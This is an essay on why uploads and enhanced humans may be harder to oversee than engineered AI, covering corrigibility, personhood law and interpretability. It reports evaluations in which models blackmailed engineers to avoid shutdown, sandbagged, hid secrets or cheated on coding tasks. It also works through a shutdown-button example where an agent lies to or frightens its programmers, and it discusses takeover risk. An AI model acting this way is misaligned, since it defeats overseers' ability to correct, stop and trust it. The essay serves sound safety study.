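# Why human-derived superintelligences may be harder to oversee and correct than engineered AI

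## What oversight involves and which minds would come from humans

Overseeing a powerful mind means inspecting, testing, modifying and stopping it, so that people can catch and correct its mistakes or bad aims. People mostly discuss oversight in connection with artificial intelligence, because several companies are trying to build a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. But a superintelligence might also start from a human being. Engineers might copy a brain into software and run it at high speed, or doctors might raise a living person's intelligence far beyond today's human range. For all of these minds, oversight depends on who could discover bad aims and who could correct them.

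Oversight matters because a superintelligence would be more capable than the people overseeing it. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People have one advantage the gorillas lacked, since they can shape the stronger mind before it becomes strong. That advantage is clearest when someone builds the mind from scratch, whereas a person enhanced at forty already has aims, formed over forty years, that no engineer chose.

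### The kinds of mind

Engineered AI is an AI system that a developer builds and trains from scratch, such as Anthropic's large language model Claude. To make a large language model, the developer starts with a neural network whose weights are random numbers and adjusts them over a huge body of text until the network predicts text well. Further training makes it behave as an assistant. The result is a file of numbers that the company can store, copy and run on as many machines as it can pay for. *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces a document on the character Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the company's project as creating "non-human entities whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed our own".

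An upload, or whole brain emulation, is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Bostrom (2014) describes how one might be made in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then maps the connections between the neurons. Programmers combine this map with models of how each type of neuron works and run the result on a very large computer. If the copy is good enough, the digital mind keeps the original person's beliefs, desires and personality. Bostrom thinks a cruder process would probably come first and produce a distorted, only roughly human mind.

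A faithful upload of an ordinary person would have ordinary abilities. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes going further by scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing the processes running there. Speed alone would make a large difference, since an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would have a year of experience in under nine hours.

Not every digital imitation of a person is an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the causal processes inside a brain, from simulation, which only matches its outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report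 that it had none. Some writers would still count a language model as an upload if it imitated one individual very closely. The distinction matters for oversight because knowledge of human brains helps overseers understand the inside of an emulation but may not help at all with an imitation.

An enhanced person is a living human whose intelligence has been raised by biological means or a brain implant. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the subject and writes as tsvibt, sets a target of seven standard deviations above the mean in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). That would be an IQ of about 205, though the scale may not be meaningful that far out. He estimates that one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. His preferred method is to start a pregnancy from a cell whose genome holds many variants associated with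 high intelligence, and then wait for the child to grow up. He puts the ceiling for editing adults' brain cells at two or three standard deviations. He thinks implants would need more than a million connections to make a major difference, and current devices have fewer than ten thousand.

Nobody has uploaded a human mind or strongly enhanced a person. Researchers have long had the complete wiring diagram of the one-millimetre worm *C. elegans*, but according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), nobody has emulated its brain activity. A Stanford group will spend five years collecting data from which it hopes to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

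Enhancement has so far produced a commercial product of uncertain value. Nucleus Genomics scores embryos for parents who use IVF, and its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). That is slightly less than one standard deviation, and the company may not be able to deliver it. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) estimates that such scores account on average for about a tenth of the variation in a trait. It also quotes a December 2025 statement by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of this kind of screening.

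### The four operations

Engineered AI, by contrast, already exists, and its developers oversee it by inspecting, testing, modifying and stopping their models. They describe much of this work in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new releases.

Inspecting a model means looking at what goes on inside it. A developer holds the weights and can record every number the network computes, but explaining those numbers is a separate research field, interpretability. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a "white-box" section on the model's internals alongside the tests of its behaviour. Anthropic also checked whether the reasoning the model writes before answering contained coded messages. Inspection continues after training. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that monitoring the model's use inside the company caught rare cases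 of misbehaviour.

Developers test a model by putting it in situations, some of them fictional, and watching what it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models from across the industry faced invented ethical dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The Mythos Preview evaluations also covered subtler abilities, such as hiding a secret password, deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills, and taking an action only very rarely. The last matters because a model that misbehaves once in a hundred thousand conversations could pass most tests. Developers also run a standard audit on each new model and compare the scores. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than its own predecessor, Mythos 5. All these results help developers judge whether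 to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the company had found no new concerning alignment properties in that model and had rated the alignment risk of the more capable Fable 5 as very low.

Developers modify a model by changing its weights, usually through more training. This is easier the sooner they find a fault, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the Claude 4 models were the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Developers stop a model by halting the programs that run it or by withdrawing it from service. Stopping it doesn't delete the weights, so they can start it again.

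### Corrigibility

All of this is much easier if the mind goes along with it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the field its word for that disposition. They call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they list four things this must include at least:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
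- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Soares and colleagues expect nearly every rational agent to lack this disposition unless someone finds a way to build it in. An agent will usually achieve more of its current goal by continuing to pursue it, so shutting the agent down or changing its goal would usually set back its current goal. This is true even if the agent understands that its makers intended something else.

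The simplest case Soares and colleagues consider is a shutdown button, and a made-up example shows why it is hard to get right. Suppose an agent's ordinary task is worth 100 points to it if nobody presses the button, and there is an even chance that somebody will. The programmers also give it points for shutting down when they press. If the shutdown reward is 0, the agent expects 50 points from behaving normally. If lying to the programmers would take 5 points off the task's value but cut the chance of a press to one in ten, the agent expects 85.5 points from lying, so it lies. If the reward is 200, the agent expects 150 points from behaving normally, but 189.5 from an alarming stunt that takes 5 points off the task's value and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten. It now has a reason to frighten the programmers. A reward of 100, equal to the task's full value, removes both incentives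 in this example. That reward does not ensure that any new agents the first one builds will also obey the button, and Soares and colleagues had no design that met all their requirements.

The proof concerns agents that maximise a definite quantity, which neither language models nor people do exactly. The reasoning still roughly applies, because anyone who cares about something has a motive to prevent others from changing that. The developer of an engineered AI can at least try to weaken this motive through training. In *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to put not undermining human oversight above even being broadly ethical during the current period of AI development. Anthropic says it does not want blind obedience, only that the model not work against people with proper authority who act as a check on it. Parents teach children to accept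 criticism and punishment, but rarely to let an overseer rewrite their values or switch them off.

### Whether people are aligned already

A mind that began as human might need less correction in the first place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *Corrigibility* with two others, think so, within limits. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), discusses who might solve the alignment problem, which is how to give a superintelligence aims that are good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the problem can be solved, but that present-day researchers are not clever or self-critical enough to do it. So they propose to stop frontier AI development and, among other things, to make some researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann.

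Yudkowsky and Soares see no major "human alignment" problem in augmenting researchers because humans come "pre-aligned". They argue that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else and that an augmented researcher would keep the same brain architecture and emotions, whereas they see an enormous gulf between people and even a friendly-sounding AI. Their conditions are that the enhancement must be modest and slow, and that the people must be visibly altruistic at the start and work in a well-designed institution with sensible incentives. They also grant that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. Benson-Tilsen shares their hopes and explains this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). If only a few people have access to the technology, a minority with deviant morals could capture it and escape society's control, or the few who have it might start to deviate.

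Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading* (2023), takes nearly the opposite view of uploads. He says they are not aligned with humans, or with one another, because humans are not aligned with other humans. Having human desires does not mean caring about other people's, he argues, citing Stalin, law enforcement and locks. The legal systems that keep people of ordinary ability in check still fail to solve many crimes. Uploads could run faster than their neighbours, copy themselves, keep backups and upgrade themselves, and the winner of such a race would rule over the other uploads too. To be safe with that power, a mind would need to have no selfish interests, which Dearnaley thinks is beyond even the best parents. He concludes that giving an upload an angel's morals would be technically harder than creating an AI with them, and that persuading every upload to undergo the procedure would add a "political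 nightmare". He thinks the world should build an aligned AI first and have it police the uploads.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of minds. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing slightly superhuman researchers with ordinary bodies, and they say explicitly that nobody would need to stay sane while growing into a vast superintelligence. Dearnaley is describing software that improves itself without limit. The two sides still disagree about what counts as aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares think normal human motives are enough, given good institutions, while Dearnaley thinks they are nowhere near enough once a mind has great power. His evidence about autocrats is strong on that point, though he allows that they may be a biased sample.

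His claim about technical difficulty is much less well supported, because he doesn't explain why an upload should be harder to change than an AI. One commenter on his essay argues the reverse, saying that neuroscientists already know a lot about brains and that a laboratory with full read and write access to an emulated one might produce something far more aligned than it could from an unfamiliar neural network. The commenter calls the idea dystopian and would accept it only to save humanity. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* gives some support to both positions. It lists easy access to the internals among the advantages of emulation, but also rates the danger of distorted values as much higher than with other methods, because the deep brain structures that carry much of human motivation are especially hard to model. Even before anyone enhanced it, an upload could therefore lose some of the alignment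 that Yudkowsky and Soares count on.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that uploads would be safer if they arrived early, while processors were still slow enough to make their effect on the world gradual. That argument weakens as chips get faster. They also thought the danger would depend on computer security, particularly on how easily an upload or anyone else could steal computing time.

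### A suspected plot

One example will serve for each step of the comparison. An overseer has evidence that a mind of superhuman ability is hiding a plan to seize control. The evidence is alarming and proves nothing: a few odd messages, say, and some unexplained purchases of computing power. The mind is one of the following:

- an engineered AI that runs on its developer's own servers;
- an upload, copied from a scientist who agreed to the scan, running on identical servers;
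- an enhanced person, who has a body, a passport and a lawyer.

An overseer would want to read the mind's thoughts, test it in a staged situation, change its aims and, as a last resort, stop it. An obstacle to any of these is technical if nobody knows how to do it, legal if the law forbids it, and moral if doing it would wrong the mind. An action can face one kind of obstacle without the others. Police with strong enough evidence could arrest an enhanced person, but nobody knows how to change that person's aims by surgery. A technician could restore an upload to last month's copy in minutes, but whether that would be maintenance or something closer to killing depends on what rights an upload has. For engineered AI, the obstacles today are almost all technical, and they would stay that way only as long as nobody had good reason to think such a system could be wronged.

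## Settling what moral and legal status the mind has

An overseer who suspects a mind of plotting has to know its moral and legal status before acting. Developers routinely delete programs, but police who killed a human suspect as freely would be committing murder. The mind's status determines which later steps the overseer may take and whose permission the overseer needs.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that anyone who mistreats it wrongs the being itself and not only its owner. Legal personhood is standing in law to hold rights and duties and to go to court. Things often have one without the other. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) points out that corporations and ships are already legal persons, though hardly anyone thinks a ship can suffer. Cruelty laws protect many animals, yet American courts have refused every request to recognise an animal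 as a person. Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate protections and powers, and a being can hold only some of them. The bundle theory suits oversight better, because an overseer usually needs to know about one right at a time, such as whether a mind may own a computer.

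### Enhanced people

The legal status of an enhanced person is easy to settle. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this a treaty obligation, which governments may not suspend even in a national emergency. Neither document gives a lesser status to people who are unusually intelligent or dangerous. The law restricts children, prisoners and adults who cannot manage their own affairs because of age, a conviction or incapacity, and none of these grounds applies to an adult who is unusual only in having an IQ of 205.

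A legislature could hardly avoid this by classifying such a person as something other than human, because the genetic method Benson-Tilsen prefers gives an embryo variants that ordinary people already carry. The child would belong to *Homo sapiens* by any sensible definition.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees that depend on a being's psychological capacities. If he is right, a mind with much greater capacities might have a higher status than an ordinary person. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), who discuss his view in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a being a "super-patient". Other philosophers hold that human beings already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it. Human-rights law doesn't recognize a higher status either, so an enhanced suspect could not escape arrest by claiming one.

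### Uploads

The usual case for counting an upload as a person starts from the claim that consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. In the best-known argument for this claim, David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive exactly the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the resulting silicon brain were unconscious, consciousness would have had to either vanish with one particular chip or fade while the person kept reporting vivid experiences. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would survive the operation. An upload goes further by replacing the chips with a program, and some critics accept the first replacement but not the second.

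In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and could even count as the survival of the original person, much as someone survives a coma. They add two principles against discrimination. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. Because both principles assume the same conscious experience, they can guide an overseer's treatment of a conscious upload but can't establish that an upload is conscious. Someone who thinks no upload is conscious can accept both principles without changing their mind.

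*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Under this principle, experimenters should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, so anything too cruel to do to a mouse is too cruel to do to an emulated mouse. Applied to a human upload, the rule gives it a person's protection without requiring a theory of consciousness first. The rule is harder to apply when the copy is inaccurate. A crude process might produce the distorted, roughly human mind that Bostrom expects to come first, and nobody could say with much confidence which of the original's properties it had kept.

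Several theories imply that even a perfect upload would have no experience at all:

- The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot be enough for a mind. A computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down, and he thought that a simulated brain would likewise lack the causal powers with which a real brain produces consciousness.
- The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. In his view the brain's most basic job is to keep a body within the limits it needs to survive, and feelings grow out of that work. An upload has no metabolism to regulate.
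- Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised, ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system. An ordinary computer has almost none of the right structure, whatever software it runs. Chips wired like neurons might have plenty.

Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it separates consciousness from everything that consciousness seems to do. Under the theory, a system could be highly conscious with almost no psychology, or think and talk like a person without being conscious. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about their experiences. This is a strong objection to any view that a perfect upload has no experience, since the upload would describe its inner life in the same words as the original and for the same computational reasons. The objection is not decisive, because Searle and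 Seth could reply that the upload merely inherited those words from someone who had the experiences.

Expert opinion leans towards the view that uploads could be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The median estimate of the chance that some brain simulation could in principle have subjective experience was 88%, and the mean was about 81%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 poll in which functionalism about consciousness, the theory that most easily supports consciousness in uploads, was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, though only about 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

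An upload might have moral status even if it is not conscious. Shulman and Bostrom note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness, and that a digital mind could clearly have preferences if preferences are understood functionally. They also cite the philosopher Mary Ann Warren, who thinks that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for a pet. An upload whose spouse and children regard it as the same person would have a claim on that ground too.

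### Engineered AI

Sandberg's principle does not apply to a language model, because there is no original to compare it with. Evidence about the model's moral status has to come from its structure and behaviour, and both are hard to interpret. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median probability of 70% that a machine-learning system could in principle have experiences. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system with subjective experience and roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly. The experts' median probability that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

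A broader sample gives similar figures. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also mentions research that Anthropic published in April 2026 on emotion-like representations inside its model. The researchers say these representations drive the model's behaviour, but caution that this does not show whether language models feel anything.

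Asking the system would not help much, because companies have commercial reasons to train it to give particular answers about itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that customers want companions and assistants that seem human, so companies will build systems that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. They add that developers also have a motive to train systems to deny being sentient, or to profess a love of servitude, because this avoids awkward questions about moral status.

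An upload's testimony about its experience is better evidence than an engineered AI's, because the original person could talk about pain and colour before any company had a stake in what they said. This advantage ends if anyone edits the upload.

### Laws against AI personhood

According to Liebman, no court or country has recognised an AI system as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but it never released any documents, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. An American court would therefore most likely begin by treating any software as property, with or without a special statute. The new statutes bar the court from later deciding otherwise.

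The first state law denying AI personhood, Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), rules out personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Liebman's history of the law shows that its supporters gave little thought to digital minds. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of an orangutan with rights and a Texas brothel that planned to give its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" without excepting human beings, and she had to introduce a replacement six days later. In 2024, Utah passed a law denying personhood to eleven things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects.

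Tennessee joined them in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. Its sponsors had more recent worries, and the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots on election ballots, AI chief executives and people who killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill and kept only a general definition of "person", though the state often appears on lists of states with the prohibition, including Rost's.

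In June 2026 Rost counted at least nine states whose legislatures had introduced or enacted laws of this kind. Oklahoma's House had passed its bill by 94 to 2. The idea has since spread further and across party lines. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

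None of these legislators seems to have had uploads in mind, so whether a law covers one depends on its wording. Tennessee's is the clearest. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, a "person" in the state's code no longer includes "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". This excludes uploads, since they are software programs. But the definition doesn't specify when Chalmers's patient, who begins as a natural person and ends with a brain made of chips, becomes a machine. People with today's implants don't raise this problem, since they are human beings who carry a device.

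The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would very likely cover an upload too. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods, and an upload learns, solves problems and runs on a computer. The upload's lawyer might invoke the distinction that Zanichelli and colleagues draw between emulation and simulation, and argue that the upload has human thoughts rather than simulating them. But that argument would probably fail, because the bill would also make every AI system nonsentient in law. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* proposes something similar. Another text from the Missouri House defines "emergent properties" to include unprogrammed behaviour that "appears to mimic human sentience", so a court might treat an upload's testimony that it was suffering as an emergent property.

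Utah's wording is harder to apply. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) does not define "artificial intelligence", so it is unclear whether the term covers an upload, whose intelligence came from a human being and not an engineer. The chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and a program without cells or DNA would probably not qualify. But it does not limit personhood to human beings. It bars courts and legislators from recognising personhood in eleven listed things, so an opponent would have to fit the upload into the list, perhaps as "an inanimate object". Idaho's law has a similar gap. The upload's lawyer could argue that the scientist was already a person before the scan, so the court need not grant anything new.

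The Ohio bill would prevent the scientist's upload in the suspected plot example from owning property or having its marriage recognised. Whoever created or operated the upload would own it and have a legal duty to keep it under proper oversight and control. The owner or user would be liable for any harm it did, and nobody could hold the upload liable for the plot. An overseer might find this convenient because it removes nearly every legal obstacle to reading, altering or stopping the upload, but a scientist who consented to a scan could wake up as the property of a company.

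Rost objects mainly that the laws have no built-in means of correction, such as an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Either would keep the ban on AI personhood for now, and so still serve the legislators' aim of stopping companies from blaming their software. In *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a Utah court to strike down that state's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

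### One person, many copies

A legislature that recognised uploads would have to decide what happens when one of them makes copies. If every copy had a vote, an upload could outvote a city by renting enough machines to run copies of itself before an election.

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley thinks people who expected to become second-class citizens would refuse to upload, or would campaign for upload rights while they were still alive, so a society must either prevent uploading or give uploads something close to human rights. If it grants rights, he proposes allocating them, along with votes, by original biological person. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits that person's vote and rights. If the original survives, or the upload copies itself, they all share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, so nobody gains political power by copying themselves.

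The rule works well for votes and much less well for protections. A thousand copies can hold a poll to decide how to cast one shared ballot, but they cannot share one right not to be tortured, because each tortured copy would feel all of the pain. Dearnaley leaves open how the copies should divide what they share. Bostrom and Shulman take a different moral view, holding that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. They still think a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive for making them. Restricting votes while giving each copy's experience full weight seems better, since it deals with the danger of mass-produced voters without requiring anyone to believe that the thousandth copy's pain hardly counts.

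Dearnaley's rule counts biological individuals, so it cannot be applied to engineered AI, whose instances do not come from one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the obvious alternative, one vote for each AI instance, would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

### Rights as a route to power

Besides votes, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider other rights for digital people, including a right not to be tortured, an option to be turned off, and rights to earn wages, own property, make contracts and sue. They warn that granting AI systems more freedoms could make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the systems would start from a stronger position. It could also speed up a gradual loss of human control without a takeover. But they also think more freedoms could make a takeover less likely, because an AI that can pursue its goals openly and lives tolerably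 well has less reason to deceive people or seize power.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the mind wants. Property and wages might satisfy a mind with modest aims, but a mind that wants control could use the money to gain it. In the suspected plot, part of the evidence is a set of unexplained purchases of computing power. If the mind has no right to own anything, those purchases are in themselves a breach and grounds for investigation. Full property rights would make them ordinary private business, and the overseer would lose one of the few warning signs available.

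Protection from cruelty carries less of this danger than the power to vote, trade or reproduce, but it can still interfere with oversight. Caviola and Saad's experts disagreed about whether work on AI safety and digital welfare would help or hinder each other. Some pointed out that well-aligned systems would need less coercion. Others expected monitoring and shutdown to harm digital minds, or expected welfare rules to weaken control. Bostrom and Shulman suggest adapting rights to the holder. They compare limits on a superhuman mind's freedom of speech to campaign finance laws, which restrict billionaires' political spending without reducing their status as persons.

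### Counting expected persons

Overseers will have to act before anyone settles these arguments. One way to do so is to multiply the number of minds affected by the probability that each is a person. Suppose, for illustration, that an upload has an 80% chance of being a person and an instance of an engineered AI has a 5% chance. Deleting 100 uploads, each of a different individual, then destroys 80 expected persons, and deleting 100 AI instances destroys 5. Deleting 1,600 AI instances would destroy as many expected persons as deleting the 100 uploads, and developers already run far more instances than that. Deleting a million instances would destroy 50,000 expected persons.

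The risks differ even though both totals are 80. The 1,600 AI instances are identical, so probably either all of them are persons or none are, and deleting them carries a 5% chance of killing 1,600 and a 95% chance of killing nobody. Most of the doubt about the 100 uploads is likewise about whether any emulation can be conscious, so deleting them carries roughly an 80% chance of killing 100 and a 20% chance of killing nobody. Someone who fears the worst outcome more than the average one should worry more about the AI instances, even though each is much less likely to be a person.

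How copies are counted can matter more than the probability of personhood. If all instances of one AI model count as a single possible person, as Dearnaley's rule would treat the copies of one upload, then 1,600 instances amount to 0.05 expected persons, and adding more doesn't raise the total. If each instance counts separately, even a very small probability becomes serious at the scale at which companies operate. The calculation also assumes that ending an instance destroys something, which is doubtful while the weights survive.

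Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. If the law treated the scientist's upload as property, its owner could sell it, copy it without consent or alter it during training, and might never find out that it was a person. Mistaking a tool for a person could let a company use its product's supposed moral status to resist regulation, or let an AI with no inner life accumulate money and votes in pursuit of an aim that nobody intended. A mind can also be both a person and a threat, as some human beings are, so finding out that it is conscious does not show that it is safe.

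A society could reverse a wrongful denial of personhood more easily than a wrongful grant of it. A legislature that denied personhood can grant it later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving early AI systems so that people can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer needed, though compensation would not undo what a mind had already gone through. But if a legislature wrongly gave votes and property to a billion programs, it would need the programs' votes to revoke those rights.

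## Reading a brain, an upload and a neural network

An overseer with permission to look inside the suspected plotter's mind still has to record what happens there and then understand the recording. Developers can record everything that happens in an artificial neural network, but they can explain only part of it. Doctors can't record most of what happens in a living brain. Overseers could record everything that happens in an uploaded human mind, but nobody knows how much of it they could explain.

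### Full access to a neural network

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, studies what goes on inside artificial neural networks and thinks his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) he lists his advantages:

- He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, sometimes millions of them. The recordings contain no noise, and he can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged.
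- He has every connection together with its weight. Neuroscientists who map the connections in a brain still don't learn how strong each one is, or whether it excites the next neuron or inhibits it.
- Many networks use the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the image network InceptionV1 have about 1,000.
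- He can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. If the result is a complete dog's head, the neuron is detecting heads and not just ears.
- He can switch off any neuron, set it to any value or edit the connections. One team blinded a game-playing agent to a particular enemy and left its other skills intact.
- He and his colleagues can all study the same network. They know that a certain neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, whereas a neuroscientist's animal dies or the patient goes home.

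Most of this still holds for language models, but shared weights help less because a large language model has millions of distinct neurons, even though it applies the same weights to every word.

This kind of access doesn't produce understanding by itself. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code, simple enough for students to understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then sets millions of weights that anyone can inspect, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They also note that three rules make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs do. They expect anything with broad human abilities to be even harder to summarise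 than Go, because most of what it knows is particular facts about the world. For example, no general principle implies that clowns often hold balloons.

But the overseer's question is whether the mind is planning to seize control, and that could have a short answer even if the mind as a whole has no short description. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to investigate such questions, using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. Its example is a shop's cash register, which adds numbers, does so by working through decimal digits and carrying tens, and may use gears or silicon. For a system that may be deceiving people, researchers would ask what counts as a lie and what leads the system to tell one, how it represents the truth and the intention to hide it, and which parts of the network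 do this. He, Achterberg and colleagues think interpretability researchers have concentrated on the parts and neglected the purpose of the behaviour.

Since 2021, most progress in reading neural networks has come from studying features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Single neurons are harder to interpret because one neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In March 2025 Anthropic described a way to trace how some features in a Claude model switch on others between the question and the answer. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked the rhyming word before it began the second line. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the trace showed a rough estimate of the total alongside a separate calculation of the last digit. An overseer therefore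 can't rely on a model's own account of its thinking. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and working through the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours.

A more recent result is closer to what an overseer needs. In April 2026, Anthropic reported emotion-like representations in a model, including one for desperation. When researchers artificially strengthened it, the model became more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve. A developer could watch for this pattern while the model works. But the researchers searched for patterns that matched a list of emotion words, so they could only find emotions on that list. A high reading for desperation also wouldn't show what the model intended to do, and a model that was plotting calmly might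 not produce one.

### Recording a living brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 channels, so if each channel followed one neuron, it would sample roughly one neuron in 84 million. A poll that sampled the world's population at that rate would interview about a hundred people. The electrodes also all sit in one small patch of cortex, so they don't sample the rest of the brain. An implant with a thousand times as many channels would still follow only one neuron in 84,000.

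Researchers do better with animals because they can use more invasive methods. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that by 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, microscopes can follow around a million neurons at a time, about 1% of the brain. These optical recordings are usually too slow to catch every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal, and they last only minutes or hours. Researchers generally have to hold the animal's head in place. The recordings also miss most of the brain's chemistry, since sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that alter how neurons behave.

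Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because they see physical limits on recording that don't apply to mapping. A slice of dead tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as necessary, but researchers recording a living brain have to keep the animal alive and healthy. An overseer's view of an enhanced person's brain will therefore probably stay very partial, even if implants improve a great deal.

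### Maps of dead brains

An upload starts from a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome. Software traces each neuron through images of the sliced brain, and people correct its mistakes. Because the slicing destroys the brain, an overseer could not map a living suspect's brain this way.

In 1986 John White and his colleagues published the first map of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons. The map took them about 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and combined material from several animals. He et al. cite the worm as a case where a full map was not enough to explain how a nervous system produces behaviour. Zanichelli et al. describe an experiment that revealed part of the reason. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often departed from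 the routes that the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not directly connected to.

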